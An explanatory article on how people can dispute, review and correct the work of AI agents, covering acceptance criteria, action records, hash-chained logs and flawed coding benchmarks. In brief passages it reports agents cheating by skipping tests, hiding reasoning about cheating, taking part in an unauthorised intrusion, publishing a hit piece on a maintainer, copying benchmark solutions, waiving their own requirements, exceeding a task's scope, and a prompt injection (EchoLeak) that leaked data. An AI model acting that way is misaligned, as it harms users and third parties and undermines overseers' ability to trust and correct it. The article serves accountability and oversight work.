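# Disputing, reviewing and correcting the work of AI agents

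## What it means to contest an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, sending email or issuing refunds, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, process returns, run marketing campaigns and write software. People affected by an agent's work sometimes object that the result is wrong, that nobody permitted it, or that it harmed them. Contesting the work means taking that objection to someone who can review the case, decide it, give reasons and order a repair.

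People disputed bills and clerical mistakes long before there were agents, but fewer people now watch the work as it happens. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when a user stops following each step, the work of checking moves to the permissions, logs and pause points in the software around the model. Where those are inadequate, the user has to check afterwards, often too late to change the action.

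### The terms

Every AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*, and a challenge to the agent's work goes to the principal. Törnberg (2026) explains in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that accountability has to rest on identifiable humans or organisations because people can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a UK regulator that enforces consumer law, similarly states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied the agent.

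An *affected person* is anyone the agent's action has consequences for, whether or not they asked for it. This includes the customer who typed the request and the passenger who loses their seat because someone else's booking agent cancelled the trip.

The *outcome* is what the agent delivered and every other change it made. For a coding agent, that means the new code, any messages it sent and any outside services it called. People mostly dispute what the agent delivered, because that is what they see, but the damage is often in the other changes.

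*Acceptance criteria* and *action records* should exist before any dispute starts. Acceptance criteria are the conditions, set before the work, that an outcome must meet to count as done. An action record is the stored account of one agent action: who authorised it, what the agent did, when, with what inputs and to what effect.

A *challenge* is a formal statement that a particular outcome is wrong, with a request for review. A general complaint that a shop's agent is useless doesn't qualify. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which deals with automated decisions, ties contestability to revocation, meaning that a person should get information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. Revocation suits a refused loan much better than an email that has already been sent. Someone challenging an agent's work therefore asks for review first, without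 assuming what can still be repaired.

A *ruling* is the reviewer's decision on a challenge, with reasons. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look," meaning one with impartial reconsideration, defined timelines, and an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms.

A *remedy* is what the principal does for the person harmed by an outcome. A *corrective action* is a change to the system or its use that removes the cause of the failure so that it does not recur. The two are easy to confuse, but a retailer can do either without the other. For example, the CMA advises a business whose refund agent keeps overlooking an extended returns policy to refine the prompts and workflows quickly. That helps future customers, but a customer whose return the agent has already turned down still needs the refund.

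*Closure* is the recorded judgement that the principal will do nothing more on a case. The record includes the reason and the evidence for that judgement. The parties may still disagree when the case is closed.

### Three separate questions

Someone who says an agent "got this wrong" may mean that its actions did not happen as recorded, that nobody with the authority to approve them did so, or that the result was not good enough. These complaints need different evidence, and settling one does not settle the others.

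Auditors use records to check whether the actions happened. They test for occurrence (the recorded events took place) and separately for completeness (the record includes every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates both tests with an invented firm whose document agent emails files to outsiders. The agent's log lists three such emails for the month, but the mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through, lists four. The log has a valid signature, which authenticates the entries an auditor receives but cannot reveal that an entry was never written. The agent may have bypassed its log when it sent the extra email, an entry may have gone missing, or a human may have sent the email from the account the agent uses. Zhao leaves that email undecided until another record shows who sent it.

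Permission needs its own evidence. In the same example, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, under a user's account, for an email to a press address. But the firm's policy required a prior approval that named the recipient and the attachment, held on a separate authorisation server, and the server had none. Zhao counts the email as a violation, provided the server's log is complete, even though the user may well have meant to send it. The chat confirmation is weak evidence of consent because the system under dispute produced it.

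Technical access doesn't establish permission either. A coding agent's credentials determine which files it can change, but as Shi and DiFranzo point out, they don't show what the task allowed. An instruction to "update the project" hardly covers a colleague's personal record that the agent can reach with the same login.

### Why perfect logs do not settle quality

Even if the log is complete and accurate, and the agent had valid permission for every action, the affected person can still object that the work was bad. The log cannot refute this objection because it shows only what the agent did. Deciding whether the work was good enough requires a standard and someone to apply it.

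Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, defines a good decision record as one that is true and lets a reader explain the decision, see how far it reaches, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. A record can pass all of these tests even if the decision was a poor one, because they don't cover the decision's merits. Brandes compares this to European law, where the Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. Zhao describes a related limit in auditing: no set of log fields can settle whether a rule such as "discloses no identifying information" was followed, because that depends on meaning.

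Writing the standard down as automatic tests makes it possible to log quality, but only up to a point. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of open-source software review 296 code changes by AI agents without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so newer ones may well do better. The reviewers' inconsistency is harder to discount. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted months or years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

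Reviewing open-ended work depends even more on judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model credits to answer each. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and objected among other things that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues used detailed logs to work out how the agents went wrong (for instance, they responded to criticism by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction), but the verdict came from people who knew the subject. With only two papers, and graders who knew that an AI had written the work, the scores are weak evidence about agents in general, but they are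 decent evidence that a well-documented process can end in work an expert will not accept.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *GDPval* (2025), specialists ranked finished work from their own occupations and agreed with one another 71% of the time. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

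A ruling on quality is a judgement, and two competent reviewers can honestly reach different ones. Review is still worthwhile, but the reviewer has to name the standard, and a standard the parties set before the work deserves more weight than one the reviewer supplies afterwards. The reviewer also has to be clear about the kind of error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) distinguishes decisions that misjudge the actual case from decisions that misjudge what the available evidence warranted. An agent that refuses a refund because a courier's file wrongly lists a parcel as delivered has misjudged the case and cost the customer money, though it may have read its evidence correctly.

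All this rests on an older idea of accountability, which Brandes takes from the scholar Mark Bovens: an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and attach consequences. A log can serve as evidence, but the forum must still question the actor, judge its conduct and decide on any consequences.

### How agent work differs from a single automated decision

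The standard example of a contested automated decision is a refused loan application. A system takes in data about one applicant and produces one refusal, which the applicant knows about. An AI agent's work differs in several ways, each of which makes it harder to challenge.

An AI agent's work involves many steps, and the fault may lie in any of them. Shi and DiFranzo follow an action through permission, execution, the trace it leaves, the checkpoint where someone could have stopped it, validation, recovery and contestation. They argue that this path breaks at its weakest connection. A firm might require approval before its agent deletes a file but not before it sends a message. The user receives a short summary that may omit the decisive step.

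An agent's actions can also affect systems that other people run. One application may let a user undo a change after a second has already acted on it and sent a notice to a customer. Singapore's official guidance, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, therefore starts from the risks of an agent's actions, including the range of actions it can take. Törnberg recounts an extreme example from July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI security evaluation took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

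A person harmed by an AI agent may never have used it. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026, an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement to the library. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The AI Incident Database's entry of the same title (2026), which reproduces Shambaugh's version of events, treats the episode as an allegation and lists the agent's owner as unknown. Shambaugh therefore had no known principal to whom he could address a challenge.

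Most such cases will be more mundane, such as a colleague noticing that a shared record has changed without knowing that an agent changed it. Even someone who finds out may have no way to challenge the change. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents related to agent systems and found only one that clearly described how to raise a challenge.

### What older practice contributes

A procedure for contesting an agent's work can borrow from existing practices. In an audit, the auditor reports a finding, management responds, and someone later checks that the promised change was made. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies this to a group of agents, where one agent audits whether a human approved an action before it was taken, another prepares the management response, and a later audit checks whether subsequent cases followed the updated workflow. Incident handling adds a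 search for the cause and for a way to prevent a recurrence. The law on automated decisions adds a right to be heard, though its reach varies with the country and the decision. Payment disputes add deadlines and rules on which party bears a loss. None of these is enough alone. For example, an incident team can fix a fault without ever writing to the customer, and a payment dispute can end in a refund while the fault remains.

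### An invented case

In an invented case, a customer asks an online retailer's agent to change the delivery address on an order. The agent reads the order and changes the address. It then cancels the shipment, refunds $240 and emails the customer, who still wanted the goods. The retailer is the principal, the customer is the affected person, and the outcome is the new address, the cancelled shipment, the refund and the email together.

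## Setting acceptance criteria before the work starts

Suppose the retailer in the invented case had written down only one criterion for address changes, that the address on the order must match the one the customer gave. A reviewer applying that criterion would have to pass the agent's work, even though no parcel is on its way to the customer.

A retailer can write criteria once for each kind of task, such as address changes or returns, and a reviewer can then apply them to any order that someone disputes.

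### What a reviewer can use

A criterion is useful in a dispute if someone who wasn't there can tell whether a given outcome meets it. "The order is still active when the agent finishes" is much more useful than "Handle address changes properly" because the reviewer knows which fact to look up and for what moment.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a format for such rules. It adapts Design by Contract, a method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Song's version lists the evidence an agent needs before it acts, the outcomes that count as acceptable, the things the agent must never do, and limits on time, cost and the number of tool calls. Each rule has a permanent number and each set of rules has a version, so a reviewer can judge past work by the rules that applied when it was done. Song illustrates the method with constructed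 examples but has not tested it in a controlled experiment, so the design is plausible but has little evidence behind it yet.

Song defines acceptable outcomes as a set because an agent can often do a job correctly in more than one way. If the parcel has already left the warehouse, the retailer's agent might redirect it, or tell the customer it's too late and pass the case to a member of staff. A criterion that required one exact sequence of steps would reject some correct work.

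A check also needs to allow an indeterminate result, besides pass and fail. If a program asks the payment system whether a refund exists and the system doesn't respond, the program hasn't established that there was no refund. Song treats a failed lookup as missing evidence, and accepts an empty result as proof of absence only if the source is complete enough to justify that. Song counts an indeterminate result on a safety rule as a failure, but leaves one on a quality rule out of the agent's score and reports it separately. That works for scoring an agent across many cases, but someone still has to decide a customer's individual case.

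### Checks a program can run

A pattern check tests whether text has a certain format, such as that of a postcode. A schema check confirms that a record has its required fields and that each holds the right type of data. A test runs something and compares the result with an expected value. These checks take little effort to run, and the retailer and the customer will get the same answer if they run them on the same records. But pattern and schema checks cover only form, so a postcode can pass both and still belong to the wrong street.

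The invented case needs checks on facts. Two additions to the retailer's single criterion are enough to catch the failure:

| Criterion | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|
| The address on the order equals the new address | Pass |
| The order is still active | Fail: the agent cancelled it |
| No refund issued | Fail: the agent refunded $240 |
| The email tells the customer accurately what changed | Undecided until a person reads it |

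SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, combines checks in a similar way. Each problem comes from a real issue in an open-source project. A program grades the agent's fix with tests that the agent doesn't see. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should keep passing. "Order still active" and "no refund issued" are regression tests. They are easy to forget because they check things that were fine before the agent started.

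It also helps to run a new check before the work begins, because a check that already passes can't show that the agent fixed anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents that were meant to make software faster and that projects had accepted into their code. In 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Of 30 accepted fixes that the study measured, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 had no significant benefit or made performance worse.

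An agent's own passing test is also weak evidence that its work is correct. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first test that the agent passed in each of 893 coding runs. In about half of the runs, the agent had chosen the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches (proposed code changes) from those runs failed the hidden tests. All the runs used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the rate may differ for other models. The principal should still choose the acceptance checks and run them itself.

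### Limits on side effects

Before the work starts, the retailer can specify that the agent may only change the delivery address and send one confirmation email. Any other change fails the check. This avoids having to list everything that might go wrong, which nobody can do in advance. A criterion such as "no refund issued" is easy to think of only after an agent has issued one. A program can run the check by comparing the order, payment and message records from before and after the work. It would have caught both the cancellation and the refund without anyone having to predict them.

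A short list of permitted changes will sometimes cause harmless work to be rejected. A new address may properly change the delivery date or shipping fee, and the retailer has to add those changes to the list as it discovers them. The comparison also covers only systems that the retailer can read. Song would go further and enforce prohibitions outside the model, so that an agent handling address changes has no way to issue a refund. That is safer than detecting the refund afterwards, but it sends more customers to human staff.

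For coding agents, the equivalent is a limit on which files or functions the agent may edit. Removing unneeded edits afterwards is error-prone. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated an automatic clean-up of 6,724 agent patches, using tests to decide which edits could be removed. The clean-up removed 1,899 of 2,717 unneeded edits, but 617 stayed in because the agents' own tests depended on them. Only 57.5% of the edits it removed were unneeded.

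### When the check itself is wrong

An acceptance criterion can be precise and automatically checked but still be wrong. The best evidence comes from coding benchmarks, where people have put far more effort into the tests than most companies put into their acceptance criteria.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after three experts had independently reviewed each one to screen out unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Its detailed breakdown also counts faults in the problem descriptions.

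In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For one problem in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. An agent could fix the issue and still fail because it gave its function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three bugs.

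The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems in the audit, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Capable models keep failing problems with unfair tests, so this selection favored such problems. The figure amounts to about 82 problems. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be about 16%, but the audit did not examine them. It was also unlikely to find tests that are too easy, because models pass those and the problems are not selected for review.

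OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Unlike the February figure, these percentages describe the whole public set, though nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter as closely.

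Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro favour the agent. OpenAI found tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass, a problem the engineers identified in 9.4% of all tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of it is broken, they must be passing some of the broken tasks. Likely reasons are that the tests are weak and that a model may already have seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

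*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an earlier audit posted on the forum LessWrong, covers 100 tasks that its author picked at random rather than with a filter, and describes lenient tests as the most common issue. One task was to add a way to register without an email address, but every test supplied an address. In another, the tests required the wrong answer, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. The author used Claude, an AI model, for at least some of the analysis, so I would trust the individual examples more than the ranking of issues.

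*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026), described in the first section, seems to point the other way. Maintainers in that study also looked at a few patches that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR asked whether a particular patch was good enough to merge, whereas OpenAI asked whether the test was fair, and a bad patch can fail an unfair test. OpenAI had also picked out the problems that a strong model kept failing.

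People writing criteria can find checks that are too strict or too lenient by trying each one on a good outcome reached by an unusual route, which should pass, and on a plausible bad outcome, which should fail. Every requirement in a check should also appear in the agent's instructions. Some faults will remain, so a reviewer should treat a check's result as strong evidence but be free to overrule it with reasons. Otherwise a supplier can go unpaid for sound work that failed an overly strict check, or a customer can lose a valid challenge because bad work passed a lenient one.

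### Checks that need a person

The principal can set even criteria that need a person's judgement in advance. METR's maintainers had to give a main reason for each patch they rejected: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A project can write down many of its conventions before an agent starts, and METR expects better prompting would fix many of these failures.

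Acceptance criteria for research are harder to specify. The two agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues looked complete, but experts rejected them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, which a program could have caught. The more serious problems, such as the use of hand-picked data, required someone who knew the field to recognize them.

An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer would have recognised a good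 one.

A criterion that depends on judgement should name who judges, what they look at and which faults are serious enough to reject the work. If several reviewers are available and nobody has said whose verdict counts, the agent or its supplier can cite the most favourable one. The agent also shouldn't be able to waive a criterion. Kirgis and colleagues told agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but let a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) lift the requirement. One agent stopped exploring after five hours.

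### Time to object, and what silence means

Without a deadline for objections, a supplier never knows whether it can keep its fee, and evidence gets harder to find over time. But a very short deadline mostly protects whoever did the work. The right length depends on how long a fault takes to show. A customer can spot a wrong address in a confirmation email within minutes, but may not notice a cancelled order until the parcel fails to arrive.

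The criteria should also specify what happens if nobody objects. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes over transactions between businesses' agents, suggests a default window of 72 hours, after which the payment is released if nobody has objected. This is convenient when both sides are businesses that routinely check deliveries, since most work is presumably fine and nobody has to chase approvals.

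A deadline for objecting hurts people who don't know there is anything to object to. In the invented case, suppose the email mentions only the new address and the parcel was due in a week. Under a 72-hour rule, the customer would have accepted the cancellation before they could have discovered it. Someone who never dealt with the retailer, such as a passenger whose seat another person's agent gave up, is even worse off, because they never agreed to the deadline.

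If silence counts as rejection, the loss moves to the supplier, who can do good work and go unpaid because a client is slow or avoiding the bill. A middle course is to hold the work until someone decides. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) proposes this for contested software releases, which stay in a staging area until a named authority confirms them. Holding work makes sense only where the stakes are high or the action is hard to reverse, because holding every address change for approval would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

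For everyday work, silence can reasonably settle payment between a principal and its supplier. But it shouldn't end an affected person's right to challenge the outcome, and the deadline for objecting should run from when that person could first have noticed the problem.

### Contract terms that settle arguments early

Many companies hire an integrator, a firm that builds agents and connects them to the company's systems. The law firm Mayer Brown's guide for these companies, *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), separates four kinds of performance commitment: delivering the system, keeping it running, how well the agent performs, and what the business gains. The distinction matters in a dispute because an integrator can meet one commitment and miss another. For example, an agent that cancels orders while changing addresses might have an excellent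 completion rate, and the problem would appear only in the rework rate or in lost sales.

Mayer Brown points out that a single successful test proves little, because the same agent can behave differently on the next run. It suggests acceptance tests on an agreed set of cases, with thresholds for accuracy and speed. However, an average can hide a serious fault. Song's example is an update that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but introduces a 4% failure rate on a compliance rule, such as not leaking personal data. Song's template therefore requires the agent to pass every repeated trial on safety rules, but accepts 95% for quality.

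Even a good threshold determines only whether the integrator has earned its fee. If an agent handles 1,000 address changes and gets 95% right, the integrator may have met its contract, but 50 customers still have a valid complaint.

The contract should also cover what the integrator needs from the company, such as access to data and timely approvals. Mayer Brown advises making these dependencies specific enough to tell who caused a missed target. An integrator that blames the company should have to give prompt notice and show through a root-cause analysis that the missing input caused the miss.

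The contract should give the company access to logs, because otherwise the supplier may hold all the evidence. Mayer Brown's list includes tool-use records, prompts and model versions, with agreed retention periods and formats, and continued access for a time after the contract ends. The logs should be kept for longer than the period for objections. These rights belong to the company, so a customer benefits only if the company shares what it finds.

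A cancellation window lets a party call off a commitment that its agent made, without proving that the agent was at fault. It is most useful when an agent deals with other organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation in a shared environment no longer has sole control of the whole system. A retailer can reinstate its own order, but it can't make a courier or hotel undo a booking unless they agreed to that in advance. The other side can't rely on the deal until the window closes, so long windows are easier to justify for large commitments than for small ones.

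Finally, the contract should name who decides. Mayer Brown recommends identifying who can suspend an agent, reduce its authority, require more human review or roll back a release. *A Contract-Centered Architecture* adds that the record of a contested decision should include who decided, when, and what evidence they considered. It also recommends that the system do less whenever nobody with authority is available. The retailer could name a manager who can reinstate orders, and remove the agent's access to refunds whenever no such manager is on duty.

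## Keeping a record that a challenger can use

The cancelled order counts as a failure under the retailer's criteria, but those criteria can't show who cancelled it or why. The retailer might believe the customer asked for the cancellation, or a warehouse worker made it. An action record stored at the time can settle this in minutes. Without one, the two sides can only compare memories and emails.

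### The fields of an action record

Each action that changes something needs its own record, so the invented case has four: the address change, the cancellation, the refund and the email. The record of the cancellation might look like this, with every detail invented:

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | Which action is in dispute? | A-1042, second of four actions under request R-318, 3 March, 09:14:07 |
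| Principal | On whose behalf did the agent act? | The retailer |
| Scope of authority | What did this task allow? | Change the delivery address; send one confirmation email |
| Policy and model version | Which rules and software applied? | Address-change policy 4; order agent 2.3, with the exact model version |
| Inputs | What information did the agent have? | The customer's message with the new address; order status "packed" |
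| Tool call | What exactly did the agent do? | Cancel shipment, order 5520 |
| Resulting state | What changed? | Shipment "packed" before, "cancelled" after, according to the warehouse system |
| Approvals | Who agreed to it beforehand? | Nobody |
| Reversal handle | What does someone need to undo it? | Warehouse reference W-77, valid until the goods go back on the shelf |

The scope and the tool call are most of the evidence the customer needs. They show that the task allowed an address change and an email, but the agent cancelled a shipment. The request number links the cancellation to the refund and the email, so the customer can challenge all three at once without knowing how the agent works.

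The recorded tool call should include its arguments, the details that determine its effect, such as an order number or an email's recipient. Even some published designs omit these. Zhao points to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not its recipient. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, print a sample log from an email agent. The log shows that the agent drafted an email and waited for a person's approval, but it omits the recipient and the finished text.

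If the log contained only "shipment cancelled", a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent chose the wrong tool or the address-change tool malfunctioned and cancelled the order. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports, lists both as possible causes, along with wrong arguments and tool calls in the wrong sequence. It also recommends tracking the authentication tokens that give tools their access, because they help establish whose permissions the agent used. A record should hold a token's identifier rather than the token itself, since anyone who can read a working token may be able to use it.

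Ideally, different systems write different parts of the record. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's log cites an approval for an email. The authorisation server separately recorded a person granting that approval at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. Four seconds later, the mail gateway recorded delivery of a file with a matching fingerprint. An auditor can conclude, without relying on the agent's account, that the firm approved this email. The retailer could similarly get the shipment's status from the warehouse and the record of the refund from its payment provider.

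### Why the agent's own account is weak evidence

A manager who asks the agent why it cancelled the shipment will probably get a fluent answer, whether or not it has anything to do with the actual cause. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the checks that the company uses to justify the action.

A reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action, is somewhat better because it is written before the action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep these traces. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace included a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But they also cite 2023 research showing that written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind a model's answer, and 2025 research showing that penalising a model for reasoning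 about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

Those experiments used older models, so they don't show how often a current agent's trace is misleading. They do suggest that a reviewer who sees the agent plan a shortcut in its trace has good reason to look for one, but that the absence of such a plan is poor evidence that the agent took no shortcut.

Reviewers may also give an agent's words too much weight. *Hearsay* (2026) studies the records written by an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Giving examiners an independent log alongside the harness's record did not improve their answers. Most of what they cited from the independent log was the agent's own words, and a log entry can prove only that the agent produced those words. *Hearsay* therefore proposes comparing the two records automatically to find events that appear in only one of them.

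The agent's explanation helps the retailer decide where to look, but records from the order, payment and message systems are better evidence of what happened.

### How a hash chain works

A retailer that controls its own log can edit it after a complaint arrives. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a code of fixed length called a digest (64 characters for SHA-256). The same text always gives the same digest, changing one character gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create a second text that matches a given digest.

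In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's digest covers the previous entry's digest, the entry's own number and its content. Here are three entries from the invented case, with made-up digests shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address changed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Shipment cancelled | 7c1e | 90b4 |
| 3 | $240 refunded | 90b4 | e25a |

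1. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value, 0000. It combines this with the number 1 and the words "Address changed", runs the hash function and gets 7c1e.
2. For entry 2, the program combines 7c1e, the number 2 and "Shipment cancelled", which gives 90b4.
3. For entry 3, it combines 90b4, the number 3 and "$240 refunded", which gives e25a. This last digest now depends on the content of all three entries.

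Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "Shipment cancelled at customer's request". A checking program recomputes the digest and gets 31fd instead of 90b4. The employee can replace the stored digest with 31fd, but entry 3 still contains 90b4 as the previous digest, so the check fails there. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain.

An employee with full access can get around this by recomputing everything from entry 2 onwards. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in a different digest, say b806. Only someone who kept a copy of e25a can detect the change. The same is true if the employee deletes the last entry, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

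The company therefore has to regularly give the latest digest to someone it doesn't control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs its log by itself. *aiAuthZ* suggests storing the latest digest in an external system that accepts additions but no changes, and *Hearsay* uses a public timestamping service. The retailer could also print the digest in the customer's confirmation email, which would cost almost nothing and give any future challenger a copy.

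Some designs add a secret key to the calculation, so that an intruder without it can't compute valid digests. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested one such design on ten-entry logs, using five kinds of tampering 100 times each. The check caught all 500 attempts, as the mathematics predicts, because the simulated attacker had no key. None of the attacks removed the last entry. A retailer that tampers with its own log already has the key, so it can compute valid digests.

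A valid chain doesn't show that its entries are true, that none are missing, or that the work was satisfactory. If the agent had written "cancelled at customer's request" in entry 2 from the start, the chain would have preserved the false reason. The three entries also pass every check even though the email to the customer isn't among them, and the signature in Zhao's email example can't reveal a missing entry either.

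### Correcting a record without erasing it

When someone finds an error in the log, they should add a correction and leave the original entry in place. To correct a false reason in entry 2, the retailer would append an entry stating that the customer never asked for a cancellation and recording who established this, when, and from what evidence. Overwriting entry 2 would break the chain. It would also destroy evidence, because the false reason may be the best clue to why the agent cancelled the shipment.

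*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a record-keeping rule for agents that label industrial data, such as readings from heating and cooling equipment. Specialist agents argue for or against a label, and a human reviewer can reject or rewrite their arguments. The record keeps rejected arguments, which no longer count towards the result, and the original text of rewritten ones. It also lists the agent, model version and reviewer for every decision, where applicable.

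Akhtar and Freeman also describe what happens without such a record. A reviewer's correction may stay in an email or support ticket that never reaches the agent, so the agent repeats the mistake. Months later, an engineer can't tell whether a faulty label came from a model, a person or a bulk import.

A reader may find the old entry and miss a correction appended to the record, so the software should show the corrected version first and link to the original.

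### What an investigator needs as well

An action record is usually enough to dispute one action, but explaining why the agent took it can require much more. Suppose the address-change tool had warned the agent that the parcel was already packed, so the agent cancelled the shipment as a workaround. The record of the cancellation alone would not show this.

Ezell and colleagues group the information that investigators need into three kinds:

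- *Activity logs* cover the instructions to the agent, any outside material it read, its reasoning traces, its outputs and actions, and the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, with times and identifiers.
- *System documentation and access* covers the exact model and system versions, settings, and a log of recent changes. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the system to reconstruct the incident.
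- *Tool information* covers what each tool can do, its version, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it.

The last kind is easy to neglect because much of it lies outside the agent. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but sometimes gives generic advice because a request limit blocks the lookup. Someone who read only the advice might blame the model. Users may also have information the company lacks, such as which permissions they gave the agent.

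Public reports rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause of a failure. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public sources that the software had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Microsoft's defences.

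The list is a proposal, not a tested minimum, and few companies would store all of it for every address change. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include the less sensitive parts and that developers keep the rest for investigators who request it.

### What public documents describe

The audit by Shi and DiFranzo also shows how much of this a member of the public can find out. Of its 63 public sources, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each source, a coder recorded how clearly it described particular functions:

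| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation: which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring traces: a history of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint placement: a pause before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Validator independence: a checker separate from the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery: a way to undo or repair effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
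| Contestability: a way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged the function not applicable to one source. The only clear description of contestability came from a general framework for designing contestable AI, not from any agent's documentation.

The partial column is so large because many sources mention human review or feedback without explaining when it happens, what the reviewer sees or what a person can get from it. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that developers mostly keep traces for debugging. A trace might show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

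The counts don't measure how common these functions are in working products. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that were detailed enough to study, rather than a random sample. Each source had to describe at least one way in which software controls an agent's actions, which partly explains the high figure for tools. Research papers also seldom describe complaints procedures, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Only one person coded the sources. The audit is still good evidence of how visible these functions are to the public, which is what matters to a customer who wants to know in advance how to object.

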